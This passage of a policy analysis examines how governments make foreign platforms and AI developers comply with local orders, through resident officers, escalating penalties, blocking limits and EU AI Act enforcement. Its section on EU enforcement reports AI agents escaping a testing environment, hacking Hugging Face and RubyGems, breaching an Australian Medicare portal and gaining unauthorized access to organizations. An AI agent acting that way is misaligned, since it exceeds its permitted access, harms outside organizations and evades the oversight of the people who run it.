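A year later, India threatened prosecution in a dispute over content. Between February 2021 and February 2022, the IT ministry issued ten orders covering 1,474 accounts and 175 tweets. On June 27, 2022, it warned Twitter to obey all the orders or lose its immunity and face criminal proceedings, according to the judgment in the High Court of Karnataka's *Writ Petition No. 13710 of 2022* (2023). The ministry threatened to prosecute the Chief Compliance Officer personally, according to JURIST's *India state high court dismisses Twitter petition against central government blocking orders* (2023).

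At a review meeting on June 30, Twitter asked the government to withdraw its orders against 11 accounts. The government withdrew 10 of them the next day. On July 2, five days after the warning, Twitter reported that it had complied with the remaining orders under protest. It then went to court over 39 of the web addresses.

Twitter complied much faster in India than X did in Brazil, where it closed its office within a day of a similar threat and held out for weeks. But India also made a concession by withdrawing almost all of the account orders Twitter had contested at the meeting. The company also had a different owner by the time of the Brazilian dispute, since Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The comparison therefore shows only that personal liability can bring quick compliance from a company that intends to stay, not that it works better in India.

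Justice Krishna Dixit dismissed Twitter's petition on June 30, 2023, and ordered the company to pay 5 million rupees, about $61,000. He remarked that even the risk of seven years in prison and an unlimited fine had not deterred the company (Jain, 2023). He also objected that Twitter had carried out the orders while secretly reserving the right to challenge them, which he called speculative litigation (Rediff, 2023).

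That second objection could work against the state. A company that obeys first and sues later gives the authority what it wants while a court considers the legal question. If this leaves the company worse off, it has more reason to refuse until the court rules.

The judgment also decided which arguments a foreign company can make. Dixit accepted that Twitter could ask an Indian court to review the orders and could rely on Article 14 of the constitution, which guarantees equal treatment and protects against arbitrary state action. But Twitter could not rely on Article 19, which protects free speech only for citizens, and it could not argue on behalf of its users. An AI developer in the same position could challenge an arbitrary procedure but could not claim that the constitution protects its model's answers as free speech.

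X lost a second case in the same court on September 24, 2025. It concerned Sahyog, a portal that the home ministry launched in 2024 to let central ministries, state governments and police forces send removal notices to intermediaries. X argued that the government could order removals only under Section 69A of the Act, which requires written reasons and review by a committee. Authorities instead send Sahyog notices under Section 79(3)(b), which removes an intermediary's immunity if it leaves unlawful material online after official notice.

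Justice M. Nagaprasanna upheld the portal and again held that an American company cannot claim rights under Article 19. *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*, by the Indian digital-rights group SFLC.in, criticizes him for barely addressing X's main point. X had accepted that the state may regulate speech, and argued only that officials should use the procedure that has safeguards. The criticism is persuasive on the safeguards. If the consequences of losing immunity are serious enough, an official's notice affects a company much as a blocking order does, even if no committee has reviewed the notice.

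Nagaprasanna also said that a company "faceless in India" could not challenge the country's laws with baseless allegations, according to LiveLaw's *X Corp Can't Challenge Indian Laws Regulating Social Media* (2025). The government had argued that X had no registered office in India and ran no business there. The resident officers therefore gave officials someone to hold responsible without giving X the standing of an Indian company.

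X appealed, and the High Court gave the government notice of the appeal in March 2026, according to LiveLaw's *Karnataka High Court Issues Notice To Centre On X Corp's Appeal* (2026). To show that it did not intend to defy Indian law, X said in the appeal that it had met 26,641 (91%) of the 29,118 government removal requests it received in the first half of 2025, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. This suggests that a company can fight a government's legal powers in court and still obey most of its requests.

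The officers' work has since become more urgent. According to Dalmia's *Checklist for Compliance*, from February 20, 2026, platforms must act on a removal order within three hours, down from 36 under the original Rules. The amendment that shortened the deadline also regulates deepfakes and other AI-generated material on platforms (Khaitan, *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*, 2026).

However, India's method would work poorly against a company that offers only a chatbot. The duty to appoint officers applies to social media services, which the Rules define as services that mainly connect users with one another. The threat of losing immunity is also weaker. Section 79 covers only other people's content, so a developer may have no immunity to lose for its chatbot's answers.

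### Russia's landing law

Russia requires foreign companies to open a local office under Federal Law No. 236-FZ, widely called the landing law. The law took effect on July 1, 2021, and the duty to open an office began on January 1, 2022. Before the law, foreign companies often ignored Russian fines, which left blocking as the only practical penalty, and blocking was procedurally difficult, according to Mondaq's *Landing of the International IT Companies in Russia*. Brazil would later face the same problem.

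The law applies to foreign websites and apps that have more than 500,000 daily users in Russia and meet at least one of four conditions. Gorodissky's *Russia demands 13 IT giants to obey new onshoring law* lists them: the service offers material in Russian or another language of the country, shows advertisements aimed at people in Russia, processes data about users there, or receives money from Russians. A large consumer chatbot could easily meet three of these without employing anyone in Russia.

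A company within the law's scope must open a branch, representative office or subsidiary. It must also register an account with Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, and put a complaint form for Russians on its website. Clifford Chance's *Landing Law* (2021) describes the law's main goal as subjecting foreign companies to the enforcement measures Russia already uses against its own businesses.

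The penalties for refusing are more varied than India's. According to CMS's *Russia adopts law forcing foreign IT companies to “land” in the country* (2021), the authorities can:

- tell users that the company is breaking the law
- ban advertising for the company or on its service
- restrict payments to it from Russians
- remove it from search results
- forbid it to collect Russians' personal data or send the data abroad
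- block the service partly or completely

Most of these measures work through advertisers, banks, search engines and access providers that the state can already reach. The state can therefore enforce the duty to appoint a representative even when a company has no representative to serve with papers. Restricting payments would affect an AI developer that sells subscriptions far more than banning advertisements would.

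Roskomnadzor demanded that 13 companies obey the law, but not all of them did. On February 16, 2022, six weeks after the office duty began, it announced that by the end of the month it would consider sanctions against those that had not started to comply, according to Global Voices' *What does Russia's new “hostage-taking” law mean for social media companies?* (2022). Russia invaded Ukraine eight days later, and many Western companies left the country for reasons unrelated to the law. The law's early months are therefore weak evidence of how well these penalties would work in ordinary circumstances.

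### The removal of the voting app

The clearest evidence of how useful local staff are to a state comes from September 2021, before the local-office requirement took effect. Allies of Alexei Navalny, the imprisoned opposition leader, had built an app that told voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party's. On August 19, Roskomnadzor ordered Apple and Google to make the app unavailable in Russia, citing the app's links to Navalny's outlawed Anti-Corruption Foundation. Four weeks later, it was still in both stores.

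The pressure increased on September 16, the day before voting began. Roskomnadzor threatened fines, and representatives of both companies attended a meeting of a commission of parliament's upper house. The regulator's deputy head said the representatives could not explain what their companies would do, according to Interfax's *Smart Voting app removed from Google Play and App Store* (2021). Vasily Piskarev, who led a parliamentary committee on foreign interference, said the companies' staff could face criminal charges.

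Both companies removed the app the next day. A person close to Google told Bloomberg that the company acted after officials threatened to imprison its local employees (Fortune, 2021). New York Times sources said officials had named specific employees, according to Meduza (2021), an independent Russian news site. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, cited AFP sources who attributed both companies' decisions partly to threats of arrest.

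The reports of these private threats rely on anonymous sources, and several may share sources. But Piskarev's warning was public, and the timing fits. An order had failed for four weeks, and Russian fines had a poor record against foreign companies, so the danger to employees probably changed the companies' decision. In terms of the compliance condition, Russia raised *E* within a day without passing a new law or cutting off a service.

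*C* was also low for Apple and Google, at least financially, because they removed one app from only one country's stores. An AI developer that had to retrain a model might be unable to comply in a day, however much it feared for its staff. An authority that threatens employees gains little by setting a short deadline for a task that takes months.

### Representatives in AI laws

By late 2026, the European Union, South Korea and Brazil had local-representative requirements that could apply to AI developers. These mostly call for a contact agent, and none requires a personally liable compliance officer like India's.

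| Provision | Which foreign providers must appoint someone | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 22 | Those offering high-risk AI systems in the EU | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 54 | Those offering general-purpose AI models in the EU, except many open-source models | In application since August 2025; the European Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
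| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 36 | Those above a revenue or user threshold | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |
| Brazil's Law 15,211/2025 | Those whose digital products children use or are likely to use | In force since March 2026 |

Article 54 covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Before offering such a model in the EU, a provider based elsewhere must give a written mandate to an "authorised representative" established in the EU, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative checks that the provider has prepared the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and gives information to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The mandate must also let the AI Office deal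 with the representative instead of the provider.

This gives the EU someone it can question and validly serve with legal documents, but the representative's duty to resign makes the arrangement fragile. *Article 54* requires a representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act to end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. The rule keeps the representative honest and gives the regulator an early warning. But the regulator may lose its local contact just as a dispute becomes serious, much as Brazil did with Rumble. The provider would then be in breach for having no representative, which is easier to prove than a fault in a model.

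The open-source exception applies when the provider publishes the model's weights and licenses the model so that anyone can use, change and share it. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains that the exception does not cover models the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. So a foreign developer of a smaller open model may have no EU representative, even though its model would be among the hardest to withdraw.

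Article 22 imposes a similar duty for high-risk systems, such as AI used to select job applicants, but the representative deals mainly with national authorities. Friedl (2025) notes that the AI Act follows a pattern set by earlier EU laws on data protection, online services and medical devices. The Article 22 duty does not yet apply. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

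The EU took a tougher approach in its Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Article 13 lets authorities hold the legal representative itself liable when the provider breaks the law. This gives the state someone it can fine without threatening an employee with prison. But fewer firms may want the role, and those that accept it are likely to charge more or demand a guarantee from the provider.

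South Korea's duty applies to a foreign AI company that meets any one of three thresholds: total revenue above 1 trillion won in the previous year (about $662 million), AI revenue above 10 billion won (about $6.6 million), or an average of more than a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of that year. A smaller company may also have to appoint an agent if it has been fined for disobeying a suspension or corrective order from the science ministry, according to the US International Trade Administration.

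The agent answers official inquiries and handles safety reports, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Under the draft decree described by Asia Business Daily, a Korean company or law firm could serve as the agent, so the provider would not need to hire an employee. The maximum fine for failing to appoint an agent is 30 million won (about $21,000), or about 13 seconds of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year.

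Critics object to this duty for opposite reasons. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the thresholds spare all but the largest foreign companies. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from an American technology policy institute, argues that Korea should drop the thresholds and base oversight on a system's impact, whether the provider is foreign or domestic. ITIF has a point that revenue is a poor measure of danger. But Korean courts can already reach a domestic company, so requiring a foreign one to appoint an agent removes an advantage more than it creates a burden. The small fine is a bigger weakness than the thresholds, because even companies above them have little reason to obey.

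Brazil's broadest local-representative duty comes from a child-protection law known as ECA Digital, not an AI law. The country's general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, passed the Senate in December 2024. ECA Digital became law in September 2025 and has been in force since March 17, 2026, according to Machado Meyer's *Factsheet ECA Digital*. The official text, *Lei nº 15.211, de 17 de setembro de 2025* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), covers any information technology product or service aimed at children or likely to attract them, wherever the provider is based. A general-purpose chatbot that teenagers use for homework would probably be covered.

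Foreign providers must keep a legal representative in Brazil who can accept court papers and official notices. According to Demarest's *Cartilha ECA Digital* (2026), the representative also answers to the courts, prosecutors and government agencies and takes on the company's obligations to the public administration in the company's name. Acting in the company's name does not by itself make the representative personally liable for the company's debts.

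Under the Civil Code, Moraes had to argue that X was still operating in Brazil after it closed its office. ECA Digital would have helped him because it covers products that children are likely to use, even if the developer has no local business. A developer could still dispute whether children are likely to use its service, especially if it sells the service only to companies.

### Are these hostage-taking laws?

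The nickname "hostage-taking laws" for such requirements comes from Jason Pielemeier, who directed policy at the Global Network Initiative, a group that defends free speech online. He argued that governments could detain a platform's employees if the company refused an order, according to Techdirt's *Governments Around The World Want To Require Local Employees Of Internet Firms*. The voting-app case two months later closely fits his warning. Russia's threat worked because it endangered people who had not made the decision.

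One argument for these laws is that they give users someone to complain to. Acharya had a complaint about tweets and no officer to send it to, and a person harmed by a chatbot's answer could have the same problem. A company that earns money from a country's residents can also reasonably expect to answer claims in that country's courts. Nagaprasanna put the principle more forcefully: "None may presume to treat the Indian marketplace as a mere playground" (quoted in South First's *Karnataka High Court dismisses X Corp’s plea challenging Union government’s blocking orders*, 2025).

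This argument justifies requiring a company to accept service, answer questions and pay its debts, but it gives much weaker support for imprisoning a local employee. X said in 2024 that its Brazilian staff had no control over what the platform blocked, and a salesperson for an AI developer whose engineers all work in California probably has no similar control either. Personal liability is easier to defend for an officer who had authority to carry out the order and chose not to.

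How a government uses such a law also depends on its courts. Germany had already required in-country representatives under its hate speech rules. WILMap's *New laws requiring social media platforms to hire local staff* (2021) reports experts' fears that governments with a record of suppressing speech would use similar laws to intimidate staff. Kesarev's *Foreign Tech Platforms Onshoring* (2021), a lobbying firm's memo, reports that the sponsors of Russia's law emphasized foreign precedents, including India's, and describes these precedents as cover for political motives. A democracy that adopts personal liability should expect less restrained governments to cite its law as a precedent.

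However, removing personal liability from a representative law would not fully protect employees. Russia threatened the staff of Apple and Google under its ordinary criminal law, before the landing law required either company to have an office. A provider faces this risk whenever it has staff, whatever their job titles, in a country whose courts will not protect them.

### Which design would move a developer with no local staff

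A resident officer gives a state more leverage than a contact agent, but only after the provider has appointed one. A developer with no local staff knows that the officer could be threatened in every later dispute, so it will weigh that risk as well as the salary. Twitter accepted the risk because it wanted to keep its Indian business and its immunity. A developer that earns little in the country would probably stay away, and one that is already defying an order has an obvious reason not to send anyone.

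A state can get a contact agent much more easily. In the earlier hypothetical case, a block cost the developer $450 million a year in revenue. Suppose a local law firm charges $100,000 a year to act as agent. Almost any developer that wants to keep the market will pay that if the state can credibly threaten a block for failing to appoint an agent, but refusing is cheaper if the only penalty is a yearly fine of $21,000, as it might be in South Korea.

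The agent does not make the developer more willing to change its model, because *E* stays at zero and the agent holds none of the developer's money. But having an agent prevents a dispute over whether the company received the order, which took weeks in Brazil, and lets the state apply other pressure sooner. A state that wants more could require the developer to deposit money or provide a bank guarantee when it appoints the agent. That would raise *P*, the penalties the state can collect, without putting an employee at risk.

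The contact agent is therefore the more practical design for a developer without local staff, as long as the penalty for not appointing one restricts payments, app store distribution or access to the service. Firms already inside the country can carry out those penalties.

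## Raising the pressure before cutting access

A local agent gives a state somewhere to send its orders but does not make the provider obey them. When a provider refuses, most authorities start with a warning or a fine and leave blocking access until last. Regulators often call this sequence an escalation ladder.

One reason to move gradually is that a judge reviewing a block will usually ask whether something milder would have worked. If the provider has already ignored a warning and a fine, the authority can use its own records to show that those measures failed.

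The other reason is that the threat of a block is strongest before the state carries it out. Once the service is blocked, the provider can measure its real losses, some users return through VPNs, and local businesses start complaining to the government. The state then has little left to threaten except a longer block.

Gradual pressure also has drawbacks. The harm that prompted the order continues in the meantime, and a provider that knows the timetable can delay complying until just before the next measure. Turkey wrote its timetable into law, so its case shows how companies respond when they know what is coming.

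### Turkey's ladder of penalties

Turkey's main internet statute, Law No. 5651, dates from 2007. In July 2020, parliament added penalties for foreign social networks that get more than a million daily visits from Turkey and fail to appoint a local representative. The steps below follow Kaya's translation in *The Turkish Internet Law*. BTK, the communications regulator, imposes the first four, and a criminal judge must approve the last two.

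| Step | Measure | Wait before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal notice | 30 days |
| 2 | Fine of 10 million lira | 30 days |
| 3 | Further fine of 30 million lira | 30 days |
| 4 | Advertising ban: taxpayers in Turkey may not buy new advertisements on the network, sign new advertising contracts or send money for them | 3 months |
| 5 | 50% cut in the network's bandwidth | 30 days |
| 6 | Cut of up to 90%; the judge may choose a lower figure, but at least 50% | None |

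The two fines were worth about €1.15 million and €3.45 million at the time, according to CMS's *Turkey adopts strict new regulations for foreign social media platforms*. A network that kept refusing would reach the last step about seven months after the notice.

The law also rewards late compliance. If a network appoints a representative at any stage, BTK collects only a quarter of the fines, and the advertising ban and any throttling order end. A network that had received both fines would pay 10 million lira instead of 40 million.

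İFÖD's *Part One*, a study by Turkey's Freedom of Expression Association, records when each platform told BTK that it would appoint someone.

| Platform | Date of notice to BTK | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | Early November 2020 | Not fined |
| YouTube | December 16, 2020 | Five days after the second fine |
| TikTok, Dailymotion, LinkedIn, Facebook and Instagram | January 8 to 18, 2021 | After the second fine, before the advertising ban |
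| Twitter | March 19, 2021 | Two months into the advertising ban |
| Pinterest | April 9, 2021 | Almost three months into the advertising ban |
| Periscope | Never | Closed on March 31, 2021, during the ban |

The first fine had almost no effect. BTK imposed it on nine platforms on November 4, and all nine were still without a representative when it imposed a second fine on December 11. Five agreed to appoint one in the eleven days before the advertising ban began on January 19. They had already incurred both fines, so fear of the ban better explains the timing.

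The threat of throttling, which BTK never had to carry out, may have influenced Twitter and Pinterest as much as the loss of advertising did. İFÖD plausibly credits the advertising ban with making both companies comply, but BTK could also have asked a judge to throttle their services from April 19. Twitter gave in a month before that date and Pinterest ten days before.

The advertising ban worked even though it was hard to enforce. It applied to advertisers rather than platforms, and *Sanctions lined up for social network platforms in Turkey*, a legal commentary from that period, noted that the law set no specific fine for advertisers who ignored it. Even so, advertisers hesitated to start new projects and questioned whether their existing contracts were still valid. The law now sets a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 lira for advertisers who break a ban.

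This record shows that escalating penalties can make large companies appoint a representative, which is a minor burden for them. The record is weaker evidence that the same penalties would make a company change its product.

### From appointing a representative to removing content

Amendments in October 2022 extended the penalties to disputes over content and made them faster. If a platform disobeys BTK's order to remove or block something, the regulator can ban new advertising on it for up to six months and immediately ask a judge to halve its bandwidth. After another 30 days, the judge can cut it by up to 90%. A platform that then obeys gets its bandwidth back, but the advertising ban continues to the end of its term.

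Prosecutors can now ask for a 90% cut in a platform's bandwidth, without any earlier penalty, if its representative withholds information that would identify a suspect in certain crimes, including spreading false information. For some other breaches, the law allows a fine of up to 3% of the platform's worldwide turnover, followed by an advertising ban and throttling.

İFÖD's *Bandwidth Throttling Practices* criticizes these measures as collective punishment, because millions of users lose a service over an obligation that only the platform can meet. The criticism is strongest where a platform loses most of its bandwidth over a single post. It applies less to the original advertising ban, which did not affect users' access.

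Turkey had not used throttling as a penalty under Law 5651 by the end of 2025, but it has often throttled platforms in emergencies under Law 5809. İFÖD lists nine such episodes between August 2016, when the power was added to the law, and September 2025. In March 2025, during protests over the detention of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, the authorities slowed social networks and messaging services in the city for about 42 hours. These episodes probably made the threat of the unused penalty more credible, because platforms knew that Turkish access providers could carry it out within hours.

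Throttling also hides who is responsible. Users see a frozen video instead of a legal notice, and many blame their connection or the platform. A government may find this convenient, but it weakens court review because people cannot challenge an order they don't know about. BTK has withheld its throttling decisions even after losing lawsuits over their secrecy.

By 2025, the platforms were obeying many Turkish orders. After İmamoğlu's detention, X hid hundreds of accounts, including his, from users in Turkey. TikTok granted 91.8% of Turkish removal requests in the first half of 2024, according to İFÖD. Meta, however, accepted fines for refusing some orders about protest content. The effect of the penalties is hard to separate from that of the companies' wish to stay in a large market.

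These penalties apply to services where users share content with one another, so they do not cover a chatbot that only answers its user. When Turkey acted against answers from xAI's chatbot Grok, it used its general power to block content.

### What courts require before a whole service goes dark

The limits on that general power come largely from cases that Turkey lost. Two were in the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the 46 members of the Council of Europe.

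*Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012) began with a website that a Turkish court considered insulting to the memory of Atatürk, the country's founder. The site was on Google Sites, which hosts pages for many unrelated people. The telecommunications authority said it could block the offending site only by blocking all of Google Sites, and the court agreed. Yıldırım, a doctoral student, lost access to his own academic site, which had nothing to do with the case.

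The European Court found a violation of Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. Turkish law did not authorize a block on the whole service. The Turkish judges had relied on the authority's technical opinion without looking for a narrower measure or weighing the harm to other users. There was also no sign that the authorities had told Google about the unlawful page and that Google had refused to act.

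*Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015) concerned YouTube, which Turkey had blocked from May 2008 to October 2010 because of ten videos. Three law professors who used the site for their work complained, and the Court accepted that active users could bring a case even though the order was not addressed to them. It again found a violation because the law at the time allowed blocking a particular publication but not an entire website.

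Turkey has since changed the law. According to Kaya, blocks under Articles 8 and 8/A must normally target the page or section that breaks the law, but may cover the whole site if the authorities cannot otherwise stop the violation. The change provides the missing legal authority for blocking a whole site, but does not settle when such a block is proportionate.

In April 2017, Turkey blocked every language edition of Wikipedia because of articles that linked the Turkish state to extremist groups in Syria. Wikipedia encrypts its pages, so access providers could not block only those articles. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that runs the site, refused to remove the articles.

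The block lasted almost three years and gave Turkey very little leverage. The foundation sells no advertisements or subscriptions, so *R*, the revenue that a block stops, was close to zero, while obeying would have let a government decide what an encyclopedia published about it. In December 2019, Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled ten to six that the block violated freedom of expression. The court found that the authorities had not shown a pressing need for the block and that an indefinite ban on the whole site was disproportionate. Access returned on January 15, 2020.

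Together, the three cases suggest that a block on a whole service is likely to survive review under these standards if:

- a statute clearly allows the authority to block the whole service
- the authority has told the provider exactly what is unlawful and given it a chance to fix the problem
- the judge has examined narrower measures and weighed the loss to lawful users
- the block ends when the need for it does, and a court can review it promptly

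The third condition is the hardest to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Access providers cannot block only its unlawful answers. If a judge considered only what these providers can do, Turkey's exception for cases where nothing narrower works would always apply, and the authority could block the whole chatbot.

The narrower measures therefore have to come from the AI provider. Suppose a chatbot generates fake nude pictures of real people. The authority could first ask the provider to filter those requests, then to switch off image generation in the country, and then to limit the feature to adults whose identity it has checked. If the image tool has its own domain, access providers could block that domain and leave the chatbot available. A judge should ask for evidence about each of these measures before considering how a full block would stop people from using the chatbot for homework,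 translation and programming.

The second condition also needs different evidence, because a chatbot may refuse a request one day and accept it in slightly different words the next. An authority should give the provider the requests it tested, the dates, the model version and how often the unlawful output appeared. After the deadline, the authority can repeat those tests and add new ones that the provider has not seen.

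Under *Cengiz*, researchers or firms that rely on a chatbot could also challenge a block, even if the developer took no part in the proceedings. An authority should therefore expect to defend its order in court even if the provider has left the country.

### The European Union's powers over AI models

The EU has a set of escalating enforcement measures designed for AI developers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office.

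The AI Office can begin by asking for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers are not enough, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code.

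*Article 93* then allows the European Commission to ask a provider to meet its legal duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission makes such a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for refusing at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

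For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion. The developer in the earlier hypothetical put the cost of obeying at $550 million, counting ten other countries that might copy the demand. The fine would outweigh that cost without any block, if the EU could collect it. Collecting should be easier for the EU than it was for Brazil, because the largest American developers have European subsidiaries and many European business customers.

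None of these four articles lets the Commission order access providers to block a model. A developer that refused to withdraw a model would face fines, but the model could stay online. A separate EU product safety law, Regulation 2019/1020, comes closer by letting authorities have third parties restrict access to a website that presents a serious risk when nothing else would be effective. The AI Office has the powers of such an authority over some AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which could include its chatbot. A drafter who used this route should expect a dispute over whether a law written mainly for physical products covers the harm in question.

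### How far the Commission has gone

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, most of them not already in informal contact with the office. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) notes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

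The Commission's tone changed after a series of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into outside organizations. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that companies should get their models under control. He added that "in extreme cases," the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall the models. A public threat is easy to make, but it loses credibility if the Commission repeats it without acting.

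OpenAI and Anthropic then became the first test. One of OpenAI's agents had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews reporting, the office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

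It is uncertain whether the Act covers what happened. Lawyers told reporters that its research exemption applies to testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay inside a laboratory. It is harder to justify once an agent has entered someone else's computers, but a court would have to apply the text as written, and *Yıldırım* shows that a measure without a clear legal basis can be held unlawful.

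In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They urged EU leaders to follow these questions with the remaining enforcement steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

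The Commission has good reason to collect facts before demanding a withdrawal that a court might overturn. But it has limited capacity to go further. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began. If companies expect each evaluation to take months, the later steps will put less pressure on them.

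### Learning of a breach in time

An authority cannot begin any of this until it knows what happened. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay," but does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be. OpenAI reported an incident in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. It filed no formal report on its agents' attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

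Australia waited even longer for information. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." The government responded by seeking tougher powers over AI companies, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

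A government in this position has public support for a new law but little leverage over the original incident, because new penalties usually apply only to later conduct. A government that waits for a crisis may also be tempted to write rules around the last failure. The most useful lesson from the Medicare case comes from the three-month silence. If the law required companies to report serious incidents within a fixed number of hours, and gave examples of what counts as serious, the authority could quickly prove a breach, whatever the company said about the harm.

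### British restriction orders

UK law allows enforcement to go from fines to cutting off a service, which the four EU articles do not. Under the Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can order a provider to fix a breach and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If the breach continues, Ofcom can ask a court for either of two orders against other companies.

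A service restriction order requires businesses that support the provider to stop doing so. The Act's examples include payment services, advertising networks and search engines that display the provider's content. The service stays online. An access restriction order, the block described at the start, is available only if a service restriction order has failed or would probably not be enough. An application for a block must therefore address whether the milder order would work.

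Ofcom can ask the court for an order without first issuing a final decision against the provider if the risk to people in the UK justifies it. The court can also make interim orders when waiting would be inappropriate. These powers reduce the main drawback of escalating in stages, which is that serious harm continues while the authority works through the earlier stages.

The Act covers AI chatbots that search several websites, let users share output with one another or publish pornographic material. Ofcom generally cannot seek either order against a standalone chatbot that does none of these things, however harmful its answers are. Unless the government's consultation leads to a change in the law, two chatbots that give the same dangerous answer could face different penalties because one of them searches the web.

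### Which measures would hurt an AI provider

Turkey's penalties suited companies that sold advertisements and carried large amounts of video. AI developers mostly do neither, so an authority that copied these penalties would waste several months on measures the developers could ignore.

An advertising ban could still matter if the chatbot were free and showed advertisements, or if the state also banned the developer from advertising itself, as Russia's law allows. Even then, a well-known product would keep most of its users.

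Throttling by a fixed percentage is also poorly suited to chatbots. A user whose connection to the chatbot fell from 100 megabits per second to 10 would notice no difference in written answers, though voice conversations and video generation would suffer sooner. A law that lists throttling should specify a maximum speed or delay for the service instead of a percentage, but such a limit is nearly a block and needs the same justification.

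The effect of a fine depends on its size and on whether the state can collect it. Turkey's two fines together came to less than an hour of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion a year. Setting the fine as a percentage of worldwide turnover would make it large enough to matter, but a small country with no access to the company's assets may never receive the money. Brazil collected only after it froze Starlink's accounts, and most AI developers have no comparable sister company with local customers.

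Payment restrictions are more promising. The state orders local banks and card companies to refuse payments to the developer, and app stores to stop selling its subscriptions. A VPN does not help a subscriber get around a refused payment, because it changes where the traffic seems to come from but not which bank issued the card. Some customers would still find foreign cards or resellers.

The hypothetical provider earned $500 million a year from consumers in the host state and another $500 million from businesses there, and a block cost it $450 million. If a payment restriction stopped 80% of the consumer revenue and 20% of the business revenue, it would cost the provider $500 million. These percentages are assumptions, but they show that a payment restriction can cost the provider more than a block while leaving the service online.

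A payment restriction should also be easier to defend in court, since people can keep using the free version. But that is a serious weakness if the free version causes the harm, because the restriction would not prevent anyone from making fake nude pictures with a free account.

A government can also stop its own staff from using the product. On October 26, 2026, Sweden's Government Offices, which serve the prime minister and the ministries, barred staff from the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude because of concerns about how the services process data, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026). The office's head of digitalization said that using tools from developers that have no formal agreement with the office could harm information security. Staff could still use Microsoft's Copilot, and some kept access to ChatGPT and Claude through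 an internal platform called Intric, according to InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026).

Sweden acted to protect its own security, not to punish disobedience. The same method could still be used as pressure, because a government can usually choose its suppliers without a court order, and private users keep their access. The Swedish tax agency and the board that runs state youth homes had introduced similar restrictions, which shows how such a decision can spread through a public sector. As the Intric exception shows, staff can sometimes still reach the same model through another supplier. The developer may then keep much of the revenue, so a measure meant as pressure has to cover the model as well as the website.

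The strongest measure short of a block is probably a ban on business use. The state would forbid banks, hospitals, telephone companies and other licensed firms to use the developer's models. The ban would cover API requests that these firms send from foreign data centers, which a network block misses. In the hypothetical case, a ban that stopped 80% of business revenue would cost the provider $400 million, almost as much as the block.

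A ban on contracts with the developer would also impose large costs on firms that have done nothing wrong. A state could reduce these costs by applying the ban to new contracts first, as Turkey did with its advertising ban, and giving existing customers, say, six months to move. The developer would start losing sales immediately, and its customers would have both time to prepare and a reason to press it to comply. However, few customers will pay to move back once they have switched suppliers, so the developer has the most to gain from getting the ban lifted in the first months.

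An authority has to decide whether it is trying to change the provider's behavior or stop an immediate harm. Payment restrictions, procurement rules and bans on business use can change its behavior over several months. If the provider refuses to act and people are being hurt now, these measures are too slow, and the authority will have to ask a judge for an interim block and explain why it skipped the earlier steps.

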